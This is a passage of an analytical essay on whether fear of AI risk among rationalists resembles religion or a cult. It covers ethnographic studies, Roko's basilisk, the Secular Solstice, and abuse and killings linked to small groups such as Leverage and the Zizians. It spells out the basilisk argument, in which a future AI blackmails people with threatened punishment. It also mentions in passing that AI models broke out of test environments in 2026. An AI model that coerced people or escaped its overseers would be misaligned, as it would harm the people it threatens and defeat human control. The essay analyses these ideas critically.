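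The story form explains some of the remaining similarity. The middle part of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story in which an AI wipes out humanity. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning cannot. They chose a dramatic form to persuade people, so the drama is weak evidence of where they got their beliefs. The drawback is that readers of a story about the end of the world will naturally think of other such stories.

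The subject itself probably explains most of the other similarities, so the best evidence of borrowing is a feature that the subject does not require. Moravec's idea of resurrecting the dead is a good example, since a forecast about computing power does not need it. Universal death is weak evidence, because every account of human extinction includes it.

Geraci's comparison has no control group, and a fairer test would include one. Researchers could mix writing about AI with warnings about nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, then ask readers to score each text for apocalyptic features that its subject does not require, without telling them who wrote it. The writing of Moravec and Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky's from 2000, would probably score well above the warnings about asteroids. The 2025 book would probably score much closer to the warnings about nuclear war.

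## What researchers saw when they observed the community

A few researchers and reporters have spent time among people who worry about AI, at conferences, on forums and at a winter ceremony in Berkeley, to learn how they behave, which similarities between texts cannot show. Observers can record rituals, emotions, shared language and who has status, but they cannot say how common a belief is, because they meet few people and do not choose them at random. They also cannot isolate what caused a belief without a comparison group, or determine whether AI is dangerous by watching people who believe it is.

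### Singler's two groups

In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler published a study of two groups that expect AI to transform human life. She observed one at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in 2016, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. About 60 people came, roughly four men for every woman. Singler took part in the discussions, including a session for newcomers. The other group was LessWrong, which she mostly read without posting. She disguised the conference's speakers, organisers and location, which protects them but makes her account of the conference hard to check.

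At the conference, Singler found what she calls existential hope. A speaker she names only as E argued that technology should phase out suffering by changing people so that they are happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that drugs its lower ranks into contentment. E replied that happier citizens would be more active, so society would not stagnate as Huxley's did. On LessWrong, she found existential despair, the expectation that machines will dominate people or wipe them out.

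Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". She looks for moments when people express fear, describes the forms it takes and traces the stories and customs behind it. In October 2018, for example, Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles, and Singler collected the replies on Twitter. Many were short, fearful jokes about Skynet. On LessWrong, people were more likely to express fear through long philosophical arguments.

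Singler explains the fear by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that people find "matter out of place" dangerous. She suggests that AI is "mind out of place", and that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. This explanation fits the Twitter replies but fits LessWrong less well, because its readers have expected minds in machines for years and mainly worry about what such machines would do.

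Singler's main finding is that moral warning, fear and calls to action occur together. E condemned the suffering that evolution has left people with, and told an audience of early-career academics that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". Singler compares this to prophecy, since prophets often criticise how people live and urge them to act before it is too late. Fear of AI on LessWrong is likewise accompanied by appeals to work on making it safe. The finding fits the concept of avertive apocalypticism but is just as broad as that concept, since doctors who campaign against smoking also criticise people's behaviour, frighten them and urge them to act.

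During the newcomers' session, Singler remarked that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about a deity, which the members strongly denied. She still thinks such groups draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously". She may be right, but no denial from members could count against a claim about unconscious borrowing.

### Roko's basilisk

Most of Singler's evidence from LessWrong concerns one episode. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had not helped create it. Readers came to call the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put a person in danger.

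Roko combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for a friendly AI. Roughly, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

The other idea was "timeless decision theory", Yudkowsky's theory of how to make decisions. In a game called the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under the standard theory, a player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But someone playing against an exact copy of themselves will make the same choice as the copy, so they get $10 by cooperating and only $1 by defecting. Under Yudkowsky's theory, players in such cases should cooperate. They don't need to communicate, or even live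 at the same time, as long as each knows enough about how the other decides.

Roko's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. An AI that wanted the best for humanity would want to exist as soon as possible.
2. It would be likelier to exist, and to exist sooner, if people who knew about existential risk gave more money to reducing it.
3. The AI cannot reach back in time to persuade them, but they can think about how it will behave.
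4. If they expect it to punish those who knew and gave too little, they have a reason to give.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that carries out such punishments.
6. People who have never thought about such an AI cannot respond to the threat, so those who have heard the argument are most at risk.

He called this an "ominous possibility", and thought the AI might punish anyone who knew the danger but didn't give all of their disposable income. He concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, and did not tell readers to obey. He also wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

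Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He deleted the post and its comments, saying that the post could give people "horrible nightmares" and encourage superintelligences to carry out their blackmail. He also banned the topic from the site for several years.

The argument is weakest at step 5. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped, so it would waste resources. A defender could reply that under timeless decision theory the AI may still benefit from being predictably vengeful. Suppose the threat makes someone help with probability *p*, the help is worth *B* to the AI, and carrying out a punishment uses resources worth *c*. The threat is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*c* to the AI. If the person ignores all blackmail, *p* is zero and the AI can only lose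 *c*. In 2010 Yudkowsky advised people to ignore every such threat. He later added that no human knows enough about a future AI for the argument to work, and that the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat without ever carrying it out.

Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong believed the argument. A few months later, an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, wrote "Yes they really do believe that." In 2014 Slate ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The ban also made it hard for LessWrong's users to explain themselves on their own site.

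The later LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* replies that almost anyone could post there and that other users did not generally accept Roko's arguments. This is the community's own account, but a 2016 reader survey supports it. Only 10% of respondents said they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, according to *Simulating Religion* (2018), an essay on the rationalists in the Christian magazine *Plough*. With about 3,000 respondents, that could still mean some 300 people, and anyone who had left the site in distress probably did not answer.

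Yudkowsky has since called removing the post "a huge mistake". He also said that the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it is about zero, and that he never thought otherwise. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes both statements. By his account, he thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work. This fits what he wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed. Critics are therefore wrong to say that he believed in the basilisk, though he took the wider danger seriously enough to ban the subject.

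### Pascal's wager and the threatening machine

Singler had analysed the episode earlier, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice even if God's existence is unlikely. Roko's argument also weighs extreme stakes that nobody can check against a sacrifice people must make now. Some LessWrong members noticed the likeness at the time, and others said they had heard the same story in Sunday school. Singler thinks the resemblance matters because the community sets its ideal of rationality against religion.

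Roko's basilisk does resemble Pascal's wager, and a standard objection to the wager applies to both. A different god might punish people for making the bet, and a different AI might punish people for helping the first one. But the basilisk threatens only people who have heard of it, and even they are safe if they refuse to give in to it. Hell, as preachers usually describe it, cannot be escaped by ignoring it. The founder also tried to stop people from spreading the idea, which is unusual for a religion.

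Singler reports accusations that the basilisk was a way to raise money for AI research. Fear of it may have led someone to donate, but anyone using it to raise money would probably not have deleted the argument and insulted its author.

One sentence in Singler's 2019 study is stronger than the evidence supports. She writes that people can respond to an AI apocalypse by choosing to "work toward the creation of the very being that threatens them", and gives LessWrong as her example. She lists Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI as a separate response. Yet Roko argued against building the machine, Yudkowsky told readers to ignore its threats, and most users rejected the basilisk argument. Singler does not name anyone who tried to build such an AI out of fear, though she quotes someone on Twitter in 2018 whose fear of the basilisk had affected their decision not to have children.

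A more charitable reading is possible. In 2010 Yudkowsky's institute still hoped to build a friendly AI, so anyone Roko's post frightened into donating would have helped fund that effort. Some people who fear AI have since founded companies to build it, and Singler's phrase describes them fairly well. But they usually say they want to build it more safely than their rivals would, a motive unrelated to being punished by it.

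### How a field forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, has studied how people who worry about AI risk produce knowledge and pass it on. She and four Princeton colleagues published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities:

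- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

A related project, according to a talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, examined the working practices of people in AI alignment.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. They say this story closely resembles real careers.

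Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the project began in 2022, when the community was still fairly small. The team started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the now disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed found that people had often read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Most of her interviewees were "very earnest", but not all called themselves effective altruists. Some people she met wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma.

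This account is more useful for judging the cult charge than most of the essays that make it, because it describes how a belief could spread without anyone giving orders. Ahmed's imaginary student finds the argument, friends and job offers in the same place, and nobody has to revere Yudkowsky. But researchers cannot easily tell from interviews whether a particular person joined because the argument was convincing or found it convincing because they liked the company. Starting from one fund's grants also makes researchers more likely to meet people with money and connections, and less likely to meet someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who came to similar fears in a different way.

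Ahmed, a critic of the field, said on the podcast that institutions had fallen for "hype" about it. That judgement looks worse since AI models broke out of test environments in 2026. Her complaint that leading figures never have to say what society would lose if they are wrong is fair, because the money and careers spent on AI risk could have gone elsewhere.

Other researchers can test her point about unreviewed work by counting how many papers cite outside checks. Keivan Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as about 28%. The pilot did not include papers from other fields, so it cannot show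 that alignment researchers are unusual. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, the field has escaped some of academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

*The Seeker's Game*, an essay on the EA Forum, is more personal. Its author went to Berkeley in February 2023, after a friend had mentioned "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area, and formally interviewed fewer than ten people. The author asked them, among other things, when they had found it difficult to voice an opinion and which topics social pressure made it hard to think clearly about. Such questions are good at bringing out examples of pressure, but they would produce some in almost any workplace or church.

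### Effective altruists in London

Critics have written a great deal about effective altruism, but few researchers have studied what its members actually do, as Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott point out in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Dan Artus studied the movement's London branch. In his unpublished dissertation, *Radical consequence and heretical knots* (2018), he asked how data and empathy fit together in members' moral lives.

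Artus disagreed with the common complaint that effective altruists care about numbers instead of people, and wrote that "one could never accuse them of not caring". They tended to work out where they could do the most good and let their feelings follow. Claire, a member he interviewed, tried to keep emotion out of her ethical decisions, but said it was fairly common for people to watch videos of factory farming when they needed motivation. Another member described giving to a local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream.

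Claire also said she relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. She deferred to their conclusions without repeating the work, but this is more like trusting a doctor's expertise than following a charismatic leader.

A volunteer whom Artus calls Sarah came to feel that she did not want to become the version of herself that the movement offered. She thanked the others for their time and left. Her departure was very different from leaving a high-demand group, but one easy departure does not show that everyone could leave so easily. A volunteer in London may have had less to lose than someone who lives and works among rationalists in Berkeley.

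Effective altruists discussed the dissertation under a forum post by Milan_Griffes (2019), *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*. One commenter was unsure how much of the London community Artus had captured, but thought that some people do leave for Sarah's reason. Another took the "heretical knot" of the title to mean that people can always do more good, so they keep doubting themselves and burn out. This resembles the striving for impossible purity that Robert Jay Lifton listed as a feature of thought reform. In London, however, the pressure seems to have come from the moral theory itself, without a leader to enforce it. Artus's evidence is mostly about charity, so it is of little use for understanding how people come to fear AI.

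### The Secular Solstice

The community's largest ritual is the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony of songs and speeches. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had grown up Catholic, held the first one in a New York apartment in 2011. The organisers' website, Secular Solstice, describes 20 friends singing about the first winter campfires and the latest technologies. They slowly put out their oil lamps, plasma balls and imitation lightsabers until only one candle was left. Then they put out the candle and sat in darkness before lighting everything again. About 50 people came the next year and 150 the year after. Groups in several countries now hold their own versions.

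The resemblance to a church service is deliberate. The organisers say openly that they looked at other traditions and took what they thought worked. Arnold wanted a tradition that reflected his new view of the world, and has called himself a "village priest". Alex Altair, a software developer who helped to organise some of the ceremonies, told Plough that the ceremonies build trust and bonds as religious rituals do. He was intrigued by the idea that the community was a kind of simulation of a religious one.

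The community did not adopt religion's belief in God. *General thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a LessWrong post by a Christian, criticised the ceremony's overall story and hoped for modest changes. A commenter answered that hostility to religion was "a feature of the rationalist community, not a bug", and that rejecting faith was an unofficial test for full membership. This sounds like a boundary that a sect might draw, but it is one person's opinion, and at least one case points the other way. According to the Plough essay, Leah Libresco, its writer's wife, partly credits discussions on rationalist sites with her conversion to Catholicism. An essay by Yudkowsky on being ready to follow the evidence helped her to give in when Christianity began to seem plausible.

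Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* (Interfaith America) describes the Berkeley ceremony on 6 December 2025. Nearly 500 people attended, and the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. A live band and a choir of 28 performed. Arnold had left the planning to others for years, but he felt he should host this one himself because AI was advancing so fast. The theatre's lights dimmed as the evening went on. Arnold sat on the edge of the stage in the dark and told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this might be the last Solstice.

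The lights gradually rose again. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of a 1948 essay by the Christian writer C. S. Lewis about the threat of nuclear war. Miles hoped that AI, when it came, would find people working, singing, playing with children and calling their elected representatives. Several members of the community gave advice on living in a world that may be doomed. One of them, Yudkowsky, stood up and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening ended with a song about people leaving Earth thousands of years from now.

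In about two hours, the ceremony combined fear, advice on how to live and a call to political action, the same combination that Singler described. It is also good evidence that the fear is sincere, at least for Arnold and the people it moved, which counts against the suspicion that talk of extinction is only marketing. But neither the sincerity nor the ritual shows whether the forecast is right. Lewis's readers were worried about a real weapon, and they also needed advice on how to live with it.

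Royster's report also shows that attendees disagreed about the event. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir who works in policy at Google, said that it felt sacred "in a way" but that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold. Amanda Luce, who had worried that the theme would exclude newcomers, wrote afterwards that the service was "for the AI Doomers" and that she had felt at home. A small minority told the organisers that they felt alienated or annoyed. Arnold wrote to Royster that it had been important to do this once but that making pessimism about AI the point of every Solstice would not be healthy, which a leader who wanted to keep his followers afraid would be unlikely to say.

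Nobody has measured how such an evening affects people's beliefs. Sitting in the dark with hundreds of others while a friend says that everyone may die could well make the danger feel more certain, even though it adds no evidence. Or attendees may already have believed it. Organisers could find out by asking ticket holders and community members who stay at home for their p(doom) a week before the ceremony and again a month later, then comparing how much each group's answers changed.

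## Reports of abuse and violence in small groups

The most serious accusations against the rationalist community concern what happened in private, in small groups whose members lived or worked together. The best-known of these groups are Leverage Research (a research organisation), Black Lotus (a festival camp) and the Zizians (a loose circle linked to six deaths). A former employee has also made accusations about MIRI and CFAR, which are much closer to the community's centre.

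Brennan compared such groups in 2025 after interviewing ten people with ties to them, along with others who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They probably told a fellow rationalist things they would have kept from a reporter. But most are anonymous, so nobody else can check their stories, and people who still talk to Brennan may be less critical of the community than those who left it for good.

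### Leverage Research

Leverage put much of its effort into a grand theory of psychology called Connection Theory, meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Researchers applied it to themselves and one another. In "charting", they drew diagrams of someone's mental processes to find the source of a problem. In "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan explains that this could do damage, because someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship when they had only been irritated that day.

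When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but over time many decided that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Colleagues' beliefs about magic could complicate even a decision about whose turn it was to buy groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

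Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, brought much of this to wider attention in an October 2021 essay. She described psychological sessions run by people who also had power over the people they treated, and wrote that she was still in serious distress long after leaving. Geoff Anders, who led Leverage, responded with a public letter expressing sympathy for former members who had suffered, and the organisation held an inquiry into their experiences.

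Brennan's interviewees said that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be unable to sleep because of panic attacks caused by her own sessions. Experiences also varied widely between Leverage's research groups. The team that incubated a cryptocurrency called Reserve worked fairly normally, while even insiders thought the groups that held ten-hour sessions were "cultier". Contented and injured former members may therefore both be describing Leverage accurately. Each group kept its research secret from the others, so the healthier groups could not act as a check on the others. Leverage was also reluctant to fire people and moved them between groups instead.

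### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. Brennan calls him an "alleged rapist" but doesn't mention any criminal charge. One former member described violated sexual boundaries and being coerced into taking drugs, but thought Dill's ideology did the most harm. According to Brennan, Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and whenever an outsider was popular, he pointed out or made up ways in which that person exploited the weak. The former member took a long time to trust people again.

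When a follower complained about his behaviour, Dill would ask several others to talk to the person. If three told him he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he would send the fourth. The follower who complained would then hear from someone who seemed to have considered the matter independently, and would never learn about the other three. If each of four followers independently has only a one-in-four chance of taking the leader's side, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

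Black Lotus comes closer than the other groups to Weber's charismatic authority, because Dill had special standing among members as the person who best understood their frameworks. Brennan thinks the camp would have been fine without him. One member had been stuck for years in a dead-end job when Dill told him he was clever enough to be in charge of construction, and he ended up managing a team of a dozen. Real benefits like this help explain why people stayed.

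### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Within days of Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, wrote on LessWrong that much of what Curzi described had parallels around MIRI and CFAR. She pointed to secrecy about research, the strain of believing that AI might soon end the world, and several psychological crises among people close to the two organisations, including her own. The community's central organisations could disown a festival camp, but her post made it harder for them to treat the whole problem as belonging to other groups.

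The post drew hundreds of comments. Some readers said its description matched what they had seen, while others who knew MIRI or CFAR well said it did not. Scott Alexander argued that a particular circle of friends had contributed more to the crises than either organisation had.

Taylor's post is good evidence that some people near the community's centre suffered badly, but weaker evidence of why. Her explanation and Alexander's could both be partly right, and people already in difficulty may be drawn to a community that offers to improve how they think. Comparing MIRI's staff with mathematics graduate students, who also do isolated and demanding work, would help to separate these explanations.

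### The Zizians

The name "Zizians" comes from Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. She and her friends combined veganism and anarchism with unusual theories about the two halves of the brain. CFAR stopped inviting her to events after staff raised concerns about her beliefs and behaviour. LaSota and her associates accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women and misusing donations, and in 2019 four of them protested in robes and masks outside a CFAR retreat. Around that time an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult and coined the name.

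The six deaths happened in four incidents between November 2022 and January 2025. No court has yet convicted anyone of any of the killings.

In November 2022 Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord in Vallejo, California, was suing members of the group for unpaid rent. By his account, several people stabbed him repeatedly and ran a sword through him. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that their attack led Lind to shoot in self-defence. Their trial is due to start in January 2027.

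On 31 December 2022 someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with two counts of first-degree murder and with conspiracy (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). The district attorney said he was certain that she had been in the house and arranged the deaths, but that he did not know who had helped her. He also acknowledged that there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). Michelle Zajko denies any involvement. In court filings she has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself (ABC News, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

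Lind survived the 2022 attack, but someone stabbed him to death on 17 January 2025, before he could testify about it. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder and allege that he killed Lind to silence a witness.

Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont carrying Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut. Maland and Bauckholt died in the shootout that followed. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. In July 2026, Youngblut's lawyer said the defence had waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence and received little of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent* (2026). A hearing in September dealt with that dispute.

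Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs, and ABC News reports that Zajko is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive and will represent herself in that case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). None of these charges against her is for a killing. Authorities describe her as the group's leader, but her lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

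The phrase "linked to six deaths" is accurate but easy to misread, because two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group. Prosecutors are trying to hold people with ties to the group responsible for killing the other four.

### Decision theory as a motive

According to Brennan, the Zizians became violent because they believed an obscure version of decision theory on which people should always escalate when threatened. Yudkowsky's advice about Roko's basilisk, by contrast, had been to ignore blackmail.

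This rule is attractive because someone known for always fighting back should receive fewer threats. Suppose that giving in to a threat does harm *y*, a fight does harm *f*, and a reputation for fighting deters a fraction *d* of threats. For each threat that would otherwise have come, always fighting does an average harm of (1 − *d*)*f*, so it is less harmful than giving in only if *d* is greater than 1 − *y*/*f*. If a fight does a thousand times as much harm as giving in, which is plausible when the choice is between paying rent and risking death, the reputation has to deter more than 99.9% of threats. It will not deter a landlord or a border guard who has never heard of the rule.

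Brennan says that members argued for this theory seriously for years before any violence, but admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative because no former members were available to interview. One former associate, who says she broke off contact in 2022, has since spoken to a magazine. The violence may also have had more ordinary motives. The first attack followed a dispute over rent, and prosecutors think Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying. Decision theory might explain why someone thought violence was justified even if the quarrel was about money. The trials may produce better evidence.

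### Why some groups went wrong

According to Brennan, the Sequences implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that people who learn it can solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this is not true. New arrivals find ordinary people whose techniques they could mostly have learned from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some newcomers then look for a group that still makes the original promise.

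That promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and the group accepted them. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of troubled organisations both inside and outside the community, told Brennan that people could have very different experiences of the same group. She thought a major factor was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

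Vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation, because Benton House took in vulnerable people too. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the community, and living there helped him.

Brennan puts more weight on two qualities that rationalists admire. "Taking ideas seriously" means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency" is the willingness to pursue a goal by unusual means. Someone with both who adopts a bad theory of psychology will start treating people according to it. Taylor told Brennan that some people who decide to think for themselves are not good enough at it to reach sound conclusions, while others "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan adds that the two qualities are hard to give up because they also helped rationalists take COVID-19 and AI seriously early on.

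How a group spent its days also made a difference. When Brennan asked interviewees about daily life, one described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. People from healthier groups talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job, or scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. CFAR also taught psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped those that did not seem to help. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they have a goal in the outside world that they can clearly fail to reach.

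This is probably good advice, but the causation could also run the other way. Members of a group that is falling apart have more reason to spend ten hours discussing their relationships and less chance of finishing a project.

High stakes made it easier to justify almost any sacrifice. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, so no amount of their time or money seemed too much to spend on his recovery. The prospect of human extinction can have a similar effect. Many people who fear AI lack the skills to work on AI safety, so they attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help, or spend hours trying to fix whatever in themselves is holding them back. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that believing every action has great meaning can make people feel powerful, but can also make them obsessed with whether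 they are bad.

The last cause Brennan gives is isolation. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and Leverage provided their meals, transport and help with their mail. This began partly to save money, but some people felt helpless after leaving. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage staff had to defend their employer whenever they went to a party and so went to fewer parties.

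### Whether beliefs or control did the damage

Brennan writes that many academics regard a group's beliefs as secondary. In their view, a leader controls people through threats, lack of sleep or isolation, and the doctrine only makes this look respectable. Most of Brennan's interviewees took pains to reject this account of their own experience. They said that isolation and bad relationships made things worse, but that the beliefs were the core of the problem.

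Snyder is the best case for their view. According to Brennan, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before the arrest beyond reading her blog, so she would have had almost no chance to control Snyder's sleep or friendships. If the charge is true, reading the blog may have been enough to lead Snyder to violence. Snyder later dictated a long letter to Yudkowsky from jail, calling himself a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that a crime should not earn anyone an audience.

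The case of Black Lotus suggests that Dill contributed more to the harm than the group's ideas did, because members had good experiences with much the same ideas when Dill was absent. Leverage is harder to classify. Its theory covered how people should treat one another, but its researchers also depended on the organization for nearly everything, and an interviewee could not easily say which did more harm.

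The interviewees also have reasons to prefer an explanation based on ideas. Their culture prizes ideas, and most people would rather say they reasoned their way into a mistake than say someone manipulated them. Brennan's finding is a good reason to study what such groups believe, but ten interviews cannot show that belief usually matters more than control.

### How common the problem is

These cases drew attention because they went badly, so they cannot show how an average rationalist house works. Yudkowsky led none of the groups. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted that rationalists were more dysfunctional than other people and suspected they were only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder also happen outside this community, but rarely in connection with a theory of decision-making.

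The table gives a rough estimate of the share of the community that belongs to groups with very strange beliefs, but the result depends on group and community sizes that nobody knows. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" such groups, including some that seem to have done no harm. The table takes six groups, assumes an average size for each, and divides the total membership by two assumed sizes for the community. The lower figure is meant to cover people whose work or social life revolves around the community, and the higher one adds people who regularly attend events.

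| Assumed size of the community | 5 people per group | 15 people per group | 30 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.9% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 60. They are probably too high, because the groups formed over about 15 years, during which many people joined the community and left. If members stay for five years on average and the community's size is constant, about four times as many people will have belonged to it over that period as belong at any one time. The middle estimate for the smaller community would then fall from 4.5% to about 1.1%. However, Brennan may have missed groups that never attracted attention.

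Prosecutors attribute four killings to people with ties to the Zizians, which does not obviously put the rationalist community's total above the national average. The United States has roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, 2,000 people would commit about two in 15 years, and 20,000 people would commit about 18. But well-educated people with professional jobs commit far fewer murders than average. If their rate were a tenth of the national one, the expected numbers would be about 0.2 and 1.8, and four would look high. All four killings also involve a single small circle, so they are better evidence about that circle than about how violent rationalists are in general.

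For a proper comparison, researchers would first define a harmful group, then search equally hard for such groups in several similar settings, such as Bay Area start-ups whose staff live together, other Burning Man camps, meditation communities and radical political groups. Brennan notes that groups outside the rationalist community, from the Esalen Institute to practitioners of Circling, have shared the Bay Area's obsession with how the mind works. If those groups became harmful just as often, the region would be a better explanation than the Sequences.

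### What the community is responsible for

Critics can fairly argue that a community that keeps producing such groups bears some responsibility for them, whether or not they are more common there than elsewhere, and even if nobody at its centre approved of what they did. A university where several student societies have injured recruits has to act, even if other universities are just as bad. The community also supplies most of the causes Brennan identifies. It makes the promises, admires people who act on strange conclusions, and tells them that the future of humanity is at stake. It also introduced many of the groups' members to one another.

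The rationalist community as a whole has no membership list and no authority over a private house, but its organisations decide whom to invite, employ and fund. Their record is mixed. CFAR eventually kept LaSota away, but a committee had earlier overruled Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, when she tried to exclude LaSota from a programme. The poor handling of abuse allegations that Duncan cited also counts against CFAR. It is fair to blame CFAR and similar organisations for such decisions, but not someone who reads LessWrong in another country.

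Excluding someone protects those who remain but leaves the excluded person with fewer friends who might disagree with them. Brennan advises rationalists to stay in touch with people in a troubled group and talk with them normally, without making them defend the group. This is sensible when a friend at Leverage has stopped going to parties, but nobody should have to stay friends with someone who frightens them.

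Brennan also wants the community to be honest about how few people will find work in AI safety, and to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things a person should not do even when they have a very good argument for them. Brennan advises individuals to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Before accepting something because everyone around them believes it, they should check the argument themselves or ask someone they did not meet through the group.

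## Whether belief in AI risk depends on Yudkowsky

Asking an outsider helps only if the outsider did not get the belief from the same source. If everyone who fears AI learned the fear from Yudkowsky, directly or at second hand, a thousand worried people are worth little more as evidence than one. Critics who describe a personality cult assume something close to this. Their account makes three predictions:

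1. People in the community will hold opinions close to Yudkowsky's.
2. The more contact people have with him and his work, the more they will agree with him.
3. Few people outside his reach will think that AI could end humanity.

### How close the community's estimates are to his

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's public estimate of p(doom) as above 95%. It lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, at 50% and Paul Christiano at 46%, though both have argued with Yudkowsky about AI for more than a decade. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

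The views of ordinary readers are harder to measure. The Astral Codex Ten survey draws several thousand answers and the LessWrong census has lately drawn hundreds, but readers choose whether to take either one. *ACX Survey Results 2025* acknowledges that the blog's readers are a selected population. In one LessWrong census with about 550 respondents, roughly 65% had never taken an earlier one, so a change between years may only mean that different people answered. Neither survey is a good guide to how p(doom) varies across the whole community.

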